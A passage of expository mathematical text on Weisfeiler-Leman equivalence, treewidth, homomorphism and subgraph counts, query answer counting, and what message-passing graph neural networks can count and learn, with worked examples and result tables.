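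Suppose F is a smallest graph that has an oddomorphism to B but treewidth below t − 1. It has no two-coloured cycles, since deleting the edges of one would give a smaller example. Take a tree decomposition whose bags have at most t − 1 vertices and choose a root. Each vertex has a top bag, the bag nearest to the root that contains it. Let w be an odd vertex whose top bag is as far from the root as possible. Some colour is missing from this bag. As w is odd, it has a neighbour of that colour, and this neighbour can only occur in bags further down.

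Some path starts at w, goes to this neighbour, and continues in the same two colours until it reaches another odd vertex. If the path returns to w's bag, it does so at a vertex of w's colour. Because both vertices are in one bag, merging them gives a smaller graph with the same properties. If the path never returns, it ends at an odd vertex that occurs only in bags further from the root than w's. Both cases contradict the choice of F and w.

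Complete base graphs are enough to show that k-WL is not a complete isomorphism test for any fixed k. Neuen's theorem, however, requires allowing any connected pattern as the base graph. Neuen and Seppelt prove the main step in this generality, also without games or logic. Their proof uses havens, which describe the robber's escape as a fixed rule. If B has treewidth above k, we can assign to every set X of at most k + 1 vertices of B a connected component η(X) of B − X such that η(Y) lies inside η(X) whenever Y contains X.

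Suppose ψ is an oddomorphism from F to B and F has a tree decomposition with at most k + 1 vertices in each bag. Two neighbouring bags divide F into two sides that overlap only in the vertices the bags share. Let X be the image of the shared vertices. For each vertex v in η(X), an odd number of odd vertices lie over v, and none of them is shared, so exactly one side contains an odd number of them. Counting edges as in the proof of the criterion shows that this side is the same for all v in η(X). We draw an arrow between the two bags that points to this side.

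In a finite tree with an arrow on every edge, some node has only incoming arrows. Let Y be the image of the bag at this node, and let v be a vertex in η(Y). No vertex of the bag lies over v, so all the odd vertices over v lie in the branches that start at the neighbouring bags. The arrow from each branch points away from it, so the branch contains an even number of these vertices. Their total number is therefore even, but an oddomorphism has an odd number of odd vertices over v. So B cannot have treewidth above k.

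## When can copies of a subgraph be counted?

Applications usually need the number of copies of a pattern, meaning subgraphs of the host graph isomorphic to it. *Homomorphisms Are a Good Basis for Counting Small Subgraphs* (Curticapean, Dell and Marx, 2017) mentions the search for network motifs, which are small patterns that occur more often in a gene or social network than in a random one. Homomorphism counts also include maps that send different vertices of the pattern to the same vertex of the host graph, so k-WL may determine the number of homomorphisms from a pattern without determining the number of its copies. To find out when it determines both, we first write the number of copies as a combination of homomorphism counts.

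### Removing the folded maps

Let inj(F, G) be the number of homomorphisms from F to G that send different vertices to different vertices. This equals the number of copies of F in G times the number of symmetries of F. The path on four vertices has two symmetries, so inj is twice the number of copies.

Let ρ be a partition of the vertices of F, and let F/ρ be the graph obtained by merging each block of ρ into a single vertex. If no block contains an edge, hom(F/ρ, G) is the number of homomorphisms from F to G that are constant on every block. If a block contains an edge, no homomorphism is constant on it, so the partition contributes nothing.

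For each permutation of the vertices of F, we count the homomorphisms from F to G that are constant on each of its cycles. We then add up these counts, each multiplied by the sign of its permutation. A homomorphism h is counted once for every permutation that sends each vertex to one with the same image under h. If h sends two vertices a and b to the same vertex of G, we can pair each such permutation with the one obtained by then swapping a and b. The two have opposite signs, so the contributions of h cancel. If h is one-to-one, only the identity permutation remains, and h contributes 1. The sum is therefore inj(F, G).

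A block B can form a cycle in (|B| − 1)! ways, and a cycle of length b has the sign (−1)ᵇ⁻¹. Grouping the permutations by their cycles gives

inj(F, G) = Σ (−1)^(|F| − |ρ|) · ∏ (|B| − 1)! · hom(F/ρ, G),

where |F| is the number of vertices of F, the sum runs over the partitions ρ without an edge inside a block, and the product runs over the blocks B of ρ. Curticapean and colleagues derive the same formula by Möbius inversion, a general form of inclusion and exclusion, and trace it to Lovász. They call the set of all graphs F/ρ in the sum the spasm of F.

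For the path with vertices 1, 2, 3, 4 in order, there are five partitions.

| Merged vertices | Result | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | Path on four vertices | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | Path on three vertices | −1 |
| 2 and 4 | Path on three vertices | −1 |
| 1 and 4 | Triangle | −1 |
| 1 and 3, also 2 and 4 | Edge | 1 |

Hence

inj(path on 4) = hom(path on 4) − 2 hom(path on 3) − hom(triangle) + hom(edge).

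| Host graph | hom(path on 4) | hom(path on 3) | hom(triangle) | hom(edge) | inj(path on 4) | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-cycle | 48 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Two triangles | 48 | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle with a tail | 48 | 22 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The six-cycle contains six copies of the four-vertex path, one for each set of three consecutive edges. Two disjoint triangles contain none, because each triangle has only three vertices. Colour refinement does not distinguish these two graphs, so it cannot count copies of this path, even though the path is a tree. The difference in counts comes entirely from the triangle, which is in the path's spasm.

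### Which terms matter

Curticapean and colleagues use the term graph motif parameter for any finite linear combination of homomorphism counts with fixed patterns and coefficients. The number of copies of F is an example. The WL-dimension of such a parameter is the least k such that k-WL-equivalent graphs always have the same value. Once we combine the terms for isomorphic patterns, the WL-dimension is the largest treewidth of any pattern with a non-zero coefficient.

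One half of this theorem is immediate. If all the patterns have treewidth at most k, then k-WL-equivalent graphs agree on every term and therefore on the sum. For the other half, we have to show that when terms differ between k-WL-equivalent graphs, the differences don't always cancel.

The terms can cancel for a particular pair of graphs. Let f(G) = hom(five-cycle, G) − 5 hom(triangle, G). Each term differs between the six-cycle and the two triangles, but f is 0 for the six-cycle and 60 − 5 · 12 = 0 for the two triangles. Taking the categorical product of each graph with a triangle removes the cancellation, because it multiplies the first term by 30, the number of homomorphisms from the five-cycle to the triangle, and the second by 6. Then f is 1800 − 360 = 1440 for the two triangles and still 0 for the six-cycle. Since products preserve WL-equivalence, colour refinement does not distinguish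 the new graphs either.

The general proof works in the same way. Suppose that f = Σ αᵢ hom(Lᵢ, ·), with every αᵢ non-zero, has the same value for any two t-WL-equivalent graphs. If G and H are such a pair, f also has the same value for G × K and H × K, whatever the graph K, and therefore

Σ αᵢ · hom(Lᵢ, K) · ( hom(Lᵢ, G) − hom(Lᵢ, H) ) = 0.

Each graph K with at most as many vertices as the largest Lᵢ gives one linear equation in the unknowns αᵢ (hom(Lᵢ, G) − hom(Lᵢ, H)). The coefficients come from Lovász's matrix of homomorphism counts, which is invertible, so all the unknowns are 0. Therefore hom(Lᵢ, G) = hom(Lᵢ, H) for every i. By Neuen's theorem, this can hold for all t-WL-equivalent pairs G and H only if every Lᵢ has treewidth at most t.

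Curticapean and colleagues introduced the product argument to compare running times. They showed that any program that computes f can also compute each of its terms by running on products. Seppelt applied the argument to equivalence relations between graphs. Neuen, in *Homomorphism-Distinguishing Closedness for Graphs of Bounded Tree-Width*, combined it with the theorem about treewidth to settle the case of copies. Lanzinger and Barceló (2024), in *On the Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Test for Graph Motif Parameters*, proved the theorem for all graph motif parameters, including those of graphs with labelled vertices and edges. They point out that the theorem concerns the worst case. The pairs of graphs used to prove the lower bound are intricate and need not resemble the graphs that occur in practice.

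For copies of a single pattern F, every graph in the spasm of F has a nonzero coefficient. The sign of the term for a partition ρ depends only on the number of blocks of ρ, which is the number of vertices of F/ρ. Partitions that produce the same graph therefore give terms of the same sign, which cannot cancel. So the WL-dimension of the number of copies of F is the largest treewidth of any graph in the spasm of F, which is called the hereditary treewidth of F.

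Cancellation can happen when we add the counts for several patterns. For example,

inj(path on 4) + 2 inj(path on 3) + inj(triangle) + inj(edge) = hom(path on 4),

because every homomorphism from the path is a one-to-one map from one of its folded versions. Colour refinement determines this sum, although it cannot count the triangle or the path on four vertices. In the six-cycle the four terms are 12, 24, 0 and 12, and in the two triangles they are 0, 24, 12 and 12. Both sums are 48.

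Lanzinger and Barceló also show that the value of a graph motif parameter with WL-dimension at most k can be obtained from the k-WL colours. For each such parameter, a single function, the same for every graph, assigns a rational number to each colour, and the parameter is the sum of these numbers over all k-tuples of vertices. When 2-WL is used to count triangles, for example, each ordered pair of adjacent vertices contributes one sixth of its number of common neighbours.

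### Copies that colour refinement can count

Colour refinement can count copies of F exactly when every graph in the spasm of F is a forest. If we ignore isolated vertices, only stars and the pair of disjoint edges meet this condition.

We can find this list by ruling out every pattern that folds onto a graph with a cycle. This excludes patterns that already contain a cycle, so only forests remain. If a forest contains a path on four vertices, merging the ends of that path produces a triangle. A forest without such a path consists of stars. If it has two stars and one of them has at least two leaves, we can merge two of those leaves with the ends of an edge of the other star, which also gives a triangle. Three disjoint edges fold onto a triangle too. The only patterns left are a single star and two disjoint edges, and neither folds onto a graph with a cycle. Merging leaves of a star gives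 a smaller star, and two disjoint edges fold only onto a path with two edges or a single edge.

Both counts depend only on the degrees. For s ≥ 2, the number of stars with s leaves is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(deg(v), s) over all vertices v. Two different edges either share an endpoint or are disjoint, so the number of disjoint pairs is C(m, 2) minus the number of paths on three vertices, where m is the number of edges. In the triangle with a tail, this is 10 − 6 = 4.

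Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2018), in *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance*, found the same list before the general theorem was available, by giving a pair of graphs for each excluded pattern. They also asked when colour refinement determines whether a pattern occurs at all. Exactly three more patterns have this weaker property: a path on three vertices with one disjoint edge, the same path with two disjoint edges, and two disjoint paths on three vertices. The six-cycle contains 12 copies of the first of these and the two triangles contain 18, so colour refinement cannot count its copies. But if a graph contains at least one copy, so does every graph that colour refinement does not distinguish from it.

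### Copies that 2-WL can count

A graph has treewidth at most 2 exactly when the complete graph on four vertices is not one of its minors. Arvind and colleagues use this to show that the hereditary treewidth of F is greater than 2 exactly when one can colour the vertices of F with four colours so that every two different colours appear at the ends of some edge. Adjacent vertices may have the same colour, because one can contract the edge between them when forming the minor.

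Four colours form six pairs, so a pattern needs at least six edges to fail the test. 2-WL can therefore count copies of every pattern with at most five edges. With six edges, it depends on the pattern. The complete graph on four vertices and the graph of six disjoint edges both fail, because each edge can join a different pair of colours.

For a cycle, a suitable colouring amounts to a closed walk that covers all the edges of the complete graph on four vertices. Every vertex of that graph has three edges, but a closed walk enters and leaves each vertex equally often and so uses an even number of edge ends there. It must therefore repeat at least one edge at each of the four vertices. One repeated edge serves two vertices, so at least two repetitions are necessary, and the walk has at least 6 + 2 = 8 steps. The walk

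1, 2, 1, 3, 4, 3, 2, 4, 1

has exactly eight. It repeats the edges 12 and 34 and uses the other four once. If we give the vertices of the eight-cycle these numbers in order and merge the vertices with equal numbers, we get the complete graph on four vertices.

2-WL can thus count cycles of length up to 7 but not the eight-cycle. It cannot count longer cycles either. The closed walk 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 2, 3, 4, 1 covers all the edges of K₄ in nine steps, and going back and forth along an edge adds two steps to this walk or to the eight-step one, so there are such walks of every greater length.

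A path corresponds to a walk that need not return to its start. Such a walk can use an odd number of edge ends at its first and last vertices, so it can cover every edge of K₄ by repeating only one. The shortest walk that does this has seven steps, for example 2, 1, 3, 4, 3, 2, 4, 1, and visits eight vertices, counting repeats. 2-WL can therefore count paths with up to seven vertices, but no longer ones.

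Fürer (2017), in *On the Combinatorial Power of the Weisfeiler-Lehman Algorithm*, showed that 2-WL counts cycles of length up to 6, and used the closed-walk argument to predict where it might fail. A computer count for the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, which 2-WL does not distinguish, confirmed that it fails at length 8. Arvind and colleagues settled length 7, which Fürer had left open, and determined the longest path that 2-WL can count. In the following numbers for the same two graphs, the path and disjoint-edge counts are from Arvind and colleagues, and the cycle counts are from Fürer.

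| Pattern | Copies in the rook's graph | Copies in the Shrikhande graph |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-cycle | 4032 | 4032 |
| Eight-cycle | 11,952 | 11,688 |
| Path on eight vertices | 275,616 | 274,560 |
| Six disjoint edges | 96,000 | 95,872 |

The spasm formula explains the differences. When the pattern consists of six disjoint edges, every graph in its spasm has at most six edges, and the only one of treewidth above 2 is the complete graph on four vertices. All other terms agree on the two hosts. There are 6! · 2⁶ ways to lay the six edges onto those of the complete graph, and each partition arises from 24 of them, one for each symmetry of the complete graph. This gives 1920 partitions. Every block has three vertices and contributes a factor of 2! = 2, so the coefficient is 1920 · 2⁴ = 30,720. The pattern itself has 6! · 2⁶ = 46,080 symmetries. The complete graph has 192 homomorphisms into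 the rook's graph and none into the Shrikhande graph, so the numbers of copies must differ by

30,720 · 192 / 46,080 = 128,

as they do in the table. For the eight-cycle, 22 partitions produce the complete graph on four vertices, all with blocks of size 2, and the cycle has 16 symmetries. The predicted difference is 22 · 192 / 16 = 264, which also agrees.

2-WL can count longer cycles when the host graphs have no short ones. It determines the length g of a graph's shortest cycle, and Arvind and colleagues prove that 2-WL-equivalent graphs contain equally many cycles of each length up to 2g + 1. A folded cycle of treewidth above 2 must contain a version of the complete graph on four vertices in which paths may replace the edges. The four triangles of the complete graph become four cycles of length at least g, and every edge lies in two of them, so there are at least 4g / 2 = 2g edges. As before,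 a closed walk covering these edges must repeat at least two of them, so it has at least 2g + 2 steps.

### Larger patterns

No fixed dimension k is enough to count cycles of every length. A closed walk can traverse every edge of a complete graph once in each direction, so the cycle of length (k + 1)(k + 2) maps homomorphically onto the complete graph on k + 2 vertices. That graph has treewidth k + 1, so the cycle has hereditary treewidth at least k + 1. Often a shorter cycle suffices. In the complete graph on five vertices, every vertex has even degree, so a closed walk can use each of the ten edges exactly once, and the ten-cycle therefore has hereditary treewidth at least 4. Arvind and colleagues prove the stronger statement that for each k there are only finitely many lengths ℓ for which k-WL determines whether a graph contains a cycle of length ℓ.

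Some patterns can grow without limit while their WL-dimension stays the same. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that touches every edge. A graph with a vertex cover of c vertices has a tree decomposition in which every bag consists of the cover and one other vertex, so its treewidth is at most c. Merging vertices never increases the size of the smallest vertex cover, so the hereditary treewidth of a pattern is also at most that size. For example, 2-WL can count copies of the pattern in which two vertices share ℓ neighbours, for every ℓ, because those two vertices form a vertex cover.

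A pattern of m disjoint edges folds onto every graph with m edges and no isolated vertices, and some of these graphs have treewidth proportional to m. Curticapean and colleagues cite Scott and Sorkin's result that every graph with m edges has treewidth at most 0.174m plus a term that grows more slowly than m. Since folding never adds edges, the same bound applies to the WL-dimension of the number of copies of any pattern with m edges.

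### Induced copies

An induced copy of F is a set of vertices in the host that, together with all the host's edges between them, forms a graph isomorphic to F. The two triangles contain six copies of the path on three vertices, but none is induced, because the ends of each path are adjacent.

To count induced copies, we subtract the one-to-one homomorphisms that send some non-adjacent vertices to adjacent ones. By inclusion and exclusion, the number that remains is

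Σ (−1)^|A| · inj(F + A, G),

where A runs over all sets of non-adjacent pairs in F, and F + A is F with these pairs added as edges. For the path on three vertices, this is

inj(path on 3) − inj(triangle) = hom(path on 3) − hom(edge) − hom(triangle).

Colour refinement can count copies of the three-vertex path but not induced copies. It cannot distinguish the six-cycle from two disjoint triangles, and the path has 24 homomorphisms to each graph. In both graphs, 12 of these send the path's two endpoints to the same vertex. The other 12 map the path to induced copies in the six-cycle, but none do in the two triangles, where the endpoints are always adjacent.

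If F has n ≥ 2 vertices, the complete graph on n vertices appears in the sum only when we add all missing edges and merge no vertices. Its coefficient is 1 or −1, and its treewidth is n − 1. No pattern in the sum has more than n vertices, so none has larger treewidth. The WL-dimension of the number of induced copies is therefore n − 1 for every pattern with n vertices. Zhengdao Chen and colleagues had shown earlier that it is at most n − 1, and Lanzinger and Barceló proved equality.

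One can also count all sets of r vertices whose induced subgraph has a certain property. This adds the counts of several patterns, so the term for the complete graph on r vertices may cancel. It cancels exactly when, among the graphs with the property on r named vertices, as many have an even number of edges as an odd number. If the property is being connected and r = 3, three graphs have two edges and one has three, so the term remains. Lanzinger and Barceló show that for connected subgraphs it remains for every r, and the WL-dimension is r − 1. The same is true of independent sets, which are sets of r vertices with no edges between them.

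By contrast, the property that every vertex has even degree has WL-dimension 1 for r = 3. Only the graph without edges and the triangle have this property, one with an even number of edges and one with an odd number. Colour refinement can count these two kinds of triples together, although it can count neither kind alone. In any other triple, exactly two of the vertices have one neighbour and one non-neighbour among the other two. The number of such triples is therefore half the sum of deg(v) · (n − 1 − deg(v)) over all vertices v, where n is the number of vertices in the host. For both the six-cycle and the graph consisting of two triangles, this is 18 of the 20 triples. The remaining two triples are both independent in the six-cycle and both triangles in the other graph.

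*Counting Small Induced Subgraphs* (2024) proves that the WL-dimension for this property is r/2, rounded down, for every r ≥ 2. To see why it is no larger, consider all ways to split the r vertices into two parts, and give each split the value 1 if the number of edges between the parts is even and −1 if it is odd. The average of these values is 1 if all degrees are even and 0 otherwise, so we only need patterns whose edges all run between two parts. The smaller part is a vertex cover with at most r/2 vertices, so the treewidth is also at most r/2, even after vertices are merged.

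### Finding the dimension of a pattern

To find the WL-dimension of counting induced copies, it is enough to count the pattern's vertices. For ordinary copies, one could list every way of merging the pattern's vertices and compute the treewidth of each result, but the number of ways can grow exponentially with the size of the pattern. Arvind and colleagues asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, even for dimension 2. Lanzinger and Barceló found a polynomial-time algorithm that decides, for any fixed k, whether the number of copies of a given pattern F has WL-dimension at most k.

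1. Check whether F itself has treewidth at most k. If not, the answer is no, since F belongs to its own spasm.
2. Take the finite list of forbidden minors for treewidth k. By a theorem of Robertson and Seymour, a graph has treewidth at most k exactly when it has none of these graphs as a minor. For k = 2 the list consists of the complete graph on four vertices.
3. For each graph M on the list, test whether M is a minor of some graph in the spasm of F. A fixed formula of monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over sets of vertices, expresses this property of F. By a theorem of Courcelle, one can test such a formula in linear time on graphs of bounded treewidth, and the first step has ensured that F is one.

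For fixed k, the whole algorithm takes time linear in the size of the pattern. The constant factor depends on k because the list and the formulas do.

### Counting answers to database queries

A homomorphism count can also be the number of answers to a database query. A conjunctive query lists variables and the pairs of them that must be adjacent. Some variables are free, and an answer assigns a vertex to each of them. The others are quantified, so suitable vertices for them must exist, but different choices do not produce different answers. If all variables are free, the answers are the homomorphisms from the pattern with the variables as vertices and the listed pairs as edges.

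Quantified variables can raise the WL-dimension. An example is the query for all pairs (x₁, x₂) that have a common neighbour y, where x₁ and x₂ may be equal. Its pattern, the path on three vertices, has 32 homomorphisms into the eight-cycle and 32 into two disjoint four-cycles. But each vertex of the eight-cycle shares a neighbour with three vertices, counting itself, and each vertex of a four-cycle with only two. The query therefore has 24 answers in the first graph and 16 in the second, although colour refinement does not distinguish the two graphs.

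Göbel, Goldberg and Roth (2023), in *The Weisfeiler-Leman Dimension of Conjunctive Queries*, show that the WL-dimension of a connected query with at least one free variable equals its semantic extension width. The extension width of a query is the treewidth of the graph obtained from the query by adding an edge between any two free variables that both have a neighbour in the same connected piece of the quantified variables. The semantic extension width is the smallest extension width among all queries that have the same number of answers as the original in every graph.

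In the star query, s free variables must have a common neighbour y. The only piece consists of y, so all the free variables become adjacent to one another. With y, they form a complete graph on s + 1 vertices, which has treewidth s. No equivalent query has a smaller extension width, so the WL-dimension is s, although the star itself has treewidth 1.

The upper bound comes from making copies of y. If s vertices have c common neighbours, there are cˡ ways to choose l of them with repetition, so summing cˡ over all s-tuples gives the homomorphism count of the pattern in which s vertices share l neighbours. For each n, some polynomial in c is 0 at c = 0 and 1 at c = 1, …, n. Summing it over all s-tuples gives the number of answers in a graph with n vertices, which is therefore a linear combination of homomorphism counts from patterns of treewidth at most s. Because the combination depends on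 n, the number of answers need not be a graph motif parameter, and the lower bound does not follow from the theorem about such parameters. Göbel and colleagues prove the lower bound by building a CFI pair from a pattern with enough copies of the quantified variables and showing that the query has different numbers of answers in the two graphs.

Their theorem also covers dominating sets, which are sets D such that every vertex outside D has a neighbour in D. A set D is not dominating exactly when some vertex is adjacent to every member of D in the complement of the graph, so the s-tuples that do not form a dominating set are the answers to the star query in the complement. Göbel and colleagues show that the number of dominating sets of size s has WL-dimension s.

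For a linear combination of queries, the WL-dimension is again the largest WL-dimension among the terms that remain after cancellation. The combination that expresses a union of queries can have so many terms that it is hard to tell which ones remain. *Counting Answers to Unions of Conjunctive Queries* (2023) translates logical formulas into unions of queries without quantified variables. The WL-dimension of the union is 1 if the formula has no satisfying assignment, and otherwise at least t − 1, where t is a number chosen in advance. One could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable from even a rough estimate of the dimension.

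## What can a standard graph neural network count?

The standard graph neural network is the message-passing network, or MPNN. It works like colour refinement, with vectors in place of colours. Every vertex v starts with a vector x₀(v), which holds the vertex's features or, in an unlabelled graph, the same constant everywhere. Layer i + 1 then computes

xᵢ₊₁(v) = UPDATE( xᵢ(v), AGG {{ xᵢ(u) : u a neighbour of v }} ),

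and after the last layer L, the output for the whole graph is

y(G) = READOUT {{ x_L(v) : v a vertex of G }}.

AGG combines the neighbours' vectors into one, usually by taking the sum, the mean or the maximum in each coordinate. UPDATE is usually a small neural network with the same trained weights at every vertex. READOUT typically adds up the vectors of all vertices and passes the total through another small network.

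No choice of weights lets an MPNN distinguish two graphs that colour refinement does not distinguish. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) both prove this by induction. Suppose vertices with the same colour after i rounds always have the same vector after i layers. If v and w have the same colour after round i + 1, they had the same colour after round i, and each colour occurred equally often among their neighbours. So UPDATE receives the same two inputs at v and w, and returns the same vector. If each colour occurs equally often in two graphs, so does each vector, and READOUT gives both graphs the same output.

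### Matching the algorithm

An MPNN is as powerful as colour refinement if AGG, UPDATE and READOUT never send different inputs to the same result. Xu and colleagues show that a sum meets this condition for AGG if the network first applies a suitable function to each neighbour's vector. In the triangle with a tail, the first round colours a, b and d red, c blue and e green. If red is 1, blue is 10 and green is 100, the neighbours' numbers add up to 11 at a and b, 3 at c, 110 at d and 1 at e. As long as no vertex has more than nine neighbours, the digits of the sum give the number of neighbours of each colour. Giving each colour its own coordinate also works, but the vectors must then get wider as the number of colours grows.

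Xu and colleagues turned this into an architecture, the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), whose layers compute

xᵢ₊₁(v) = MLP( (1 + ε) · xᵢ(v) + Σ xᵢ(u) ),

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a neural network with at least one hidden layer. The number ε keeps the vertex's own vector distinguishable from those of its neighbours.

A single layer of weights cannot always replace the MLP. Suppose the first layer has given every vertex its degree. In the triangle with a tail, d has neighbours of degrees 3 and 1. In the four-cycle with a tail, r has two neighbours of degree 2. Many networks multiply each number by a weight w and apply the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) before adding. But ReLU(3w) + ReLU(w) = 2 · ReLU(2w) for every w, so d and r get the same sum. With w = 1, subtracting 2 before applying ReLU separates them, giving sums of 1 and 0.

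Morris and colleagues show that a very simple layer can match colour refinement on a given graph if the vectors for different starting labels are linearly independent. The weights in their theorem may depend on the graph.

### One layer for each level of a tree

By the theorem about trees, all MPNNs give the same output on two graphs exactly when every tree has equally many homomorphisms into both. An MPNN can therefore determine the homomorphism counts of forests, which are disjoint unions of trees, and of no other patterns. By the results on copies, the only patterns whose copies it can count are stars and pairs of disjoint edges, with or without added isolated vertices.

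A network can compute a tree count by following the recursion for rooted trees. AGG adds over the neighbours, and UPDATE multiplies the sums for the different branches. The network needs one coordinate for each branch of the tree.

For example, let the pattern be a path on four vertices with an extra leaf attached to an inner vertex, and let the root be the end of the path next to that inner vertex. The root has one child, which has two children, a leaf and a vertex with one leaf below it. On the triangle with a tail, the layers compute the following numbers.

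| Vertex | Start | Layer 1: degree | Layer 2: degree × sum of neighbours' degrees | Layer 3: sum of neighbours' layer 2 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 · 5 = 10 | 28 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 2 · 5 = 10 | 28 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 3 · 6 = 18 | 28 |
| d | 1 | 2 | 2 · 4 = 8 | 20 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 1 · 2 = 2 | 8 |

READOUT sums the last column, which gives 112 homomorphisms. The tree has three levels below the root, so the network has three layers. If we root the tree at its vertex of degree 3 instead, its depth is 2 and two layers are enough. The count at v is then deg(v)² times the sum of the neighbours' degrees, and the total is again 20 + 20 + 54 + 16 + 2 = 112.

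Counting homomorphisms from a path needs no multiplication, since summing the neighbours' values ℓ times gives the number of walks with ℓ steps. Other trees need products, and a ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions. It can multiply two whole numbers exactly up to any chosen bound, but not for all whole numbers. The construction therefore gives exact counts for all graphs up to a chosen size, and larger graphs may need a larger network.

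### The error on triangles

Every MPNN gives the six-cycle and the two disjoint triangles the same output y if all vertices start with the same vector. Suppose we want the number of triangles, which is 0 for the six-cycle and 2 for the other graph. The average squared error is

( y² + (2 − y)² ) / 2 = 1 + (y − 1)²,

which is at least 1, whatever the weights and however long the training. The best output is y = 1, the average of the two correct answers, so the network does no better than a constant guess.

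For a larger collection of graphs, we can sort the graphs into groups that colour refinement does not distinguish. Within each group, the mean squared error is at least the variance of the correct answers. This bound is large for regular graphs of one size and degree, which all belong to one group, and close to zero for large random graphs, because colour refinement distinguishes almost all of them. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, cite findings that colour refinement also distinguishes all the graphs in widely used benchmark datasets. On such data, the theorem does not stop a network from giving the right number of triangles for every graph, but the network would have to store the answers for individual graphs, and nothing guarantees that it would be right on new ones.

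### Distinguishing, computing and learning

The statement that a network "can count" a pattern may mean any of the following.

- Distinguishing: for any two graphs with different counts, some choice of weights gives different outputs.
- Computing: a single choice of weights gives the correct count for every graph.
- Learning: training on examples finds such weights.

Colour refinement determines which graphs a standard graph neural network can distinguish. There are finitely many graphs with at most n vertices, so on these graphs, a wide enough network that gives different outputs to graphs with different counts can also compute the counts, because a small network after READOUT only has to map each of finitely many vectors to the right number.

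This argument may produce a different network for each n. ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Deep Homomorphism Networks over Relational Databases*, call this the non-uniform setting and note that the literature often studies it. Lanzinger and Barceló's theorem gives a fixed function from colours to numbers that works for graphs of every size, but a network of fixed size may not be able to compute it. Other papers therefore study which functions a single network can express on all graphs. *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization* (2025) lists this question as open for its own architecture and proves results only about distinguishing power.

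*Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, Villar and colleagues, 2020) was among the first papers to use counting as a measure of the power of neural networks. It defines counting a pattern as distinguishing any two graphs that contain different numbers of copies of it, and proves this equivalent to approximating the count on the given space of graphs. It shows that an MPNN can count copies of stars, even if vertices and edges carry features, but cannot count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more vertices. The paper's "2-WL" is the oblivious version, which is as powerful as colour refinement.

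### What training finds

Chen and colleagues also trained networks to count triangles and copies of the star with three leaves. They used one set of ordinary random graphs and one of random regular graphs, in which all vertices of a graph have the same degree. The table gives the squared error on test graphs divided by the variance of the correct counts, so always guessing the average would score about 1. Each cell contains the best and the median of five training runs. The graph convolutional network (GCN) averages over neighbours. The 2-IGN, an invariant graph network, works on the whole adjacency matrix, and Chen and colleagues prove that it is exactly as powerful as colour refinement.

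| Network | Random graphs, triangles | Random graphs, stars | Regular graphs, triangles | Regular graphs, stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.123 / 0.125 | 0.0002 / 0.0003 | 0.470 / 0.474 | 0.0004 / 0.0005 |
| 2-IGN | 0.098 / 0.985 | 0.0005 / 0.051 | 0.262 / 0.596 | 0.012 / 0.328 |
| GCN | 0.678 / 0.827 | 0.436 / 0.455 | 1.82 / 2.05 | 2.63 / 2.80 |

GIN learned to count stars almost perfectly and triangles only roughly, as the theory suggests. Its triangle error on random graphs is well below 1, probably because graphs with more edges tend to have more triangles, and a network can count edges. The regular graphs are harder because, if all vertices start alike, an MPNN must give the same output for all regular graphs of the same size and degree.

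The 2-IGN results show that a network that can express a count does not necessarily learn it. Across five runs on random graphs, with the same kind of network and the same task, the 2-IGN's median error for stars was almost 100 times its best error. Chen and colleagues note that their theorems do not cover optimisation or generalisation, and that they describe the worst case rather than the average.

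*Topological Deep Learning Challenge 2026* (Bernárdez, Telyatnikov and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, also found large errors for triangles. It compared 34 graph models with 31 models that also pass messages between larger structures, such as triangles or groups of vertices. The participating teams implemented the models and ran the same evaluation program on the same kinds of synthetic graphs. For triangle counting, the squared error per triangle in the test graphs averaged 0.71 for the graph models and 0.38 for the others, although several graph models that use additional structural information had a lower error than the second group's average. The two groups were almost equally accurate at finding communities of vertices, at 42% and 43%. The comparison is rough, because the organisers chose the version of each model that was best at finding communities and used it for both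 tasks.

GraphUniverse, which generated these graphs, also draws a random real-valued feature vector for every vertex. Two vertices therefore almost never start with the same vector, so the limit for unlabelled graphs does not apply to a network that uses these features. The poor triangle counts then result from training and the networks' limited size, and colour refinement alone cannot explain them.

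A trained network may do worse on graphs that differ from its training graphs. Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues (2025), in *GraphUniverse*, changed the properties of the test graphs in a controlled way and found that a model's robustness depends strongly on its architecture and on the properties of the original graphs. *End-to-End Subgraph Detection with GraphDETR* (2026) studies the related task of finding the cycles in a graph instead of counting them. All the networks it tested got significantly worse as the graphs grew beyond the training size, and MPNNs lost accuracy slightly faster than two other architectures.

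Counts are also likely to be less accurate on larger graphs, because they can grow faster than linearly. The number of homomorphisms from the star with three leaves is the sum of the cubes of the degrees, but a ReLU network extrapolates linearly when the degrees are far outside the training range. A normalised target avoids part of the problem. *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (2026) trains simple models to predict the density of triangles in random graphs with 10 vertices and tests them on larger graphs. A linear model of normalised graph statistics transfers, since the statistics mean the same thing at every size. A model that uses the raw indicators of individual triangles on the ten training vertices does not transfer, even when its predictions are averaged over random sets of ten vertices.

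*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives conditions under which training on finitely many graphs, with a penalty term added to the loss, provably produces a network that works on inputs of every size. Its examples include shortest paths and certain dynamic programming problems. More expressive power does not by itself improve learning. Maskey and colleagues trained models of increasing power on a classification task whose labels depend on the number of cycles. The moderately powerful models had the lowest test error, and the most powerful ones overfitted.

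How much the limit on counting matters depends on the task. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) observes that the bottleneck in many vertex classification tasks is the data or the tendency of vectors to become alike after many layers, while the limit on counting is the bottleneck for molecular properties that depend on the number of rings.

### Vertex features and random identifiers

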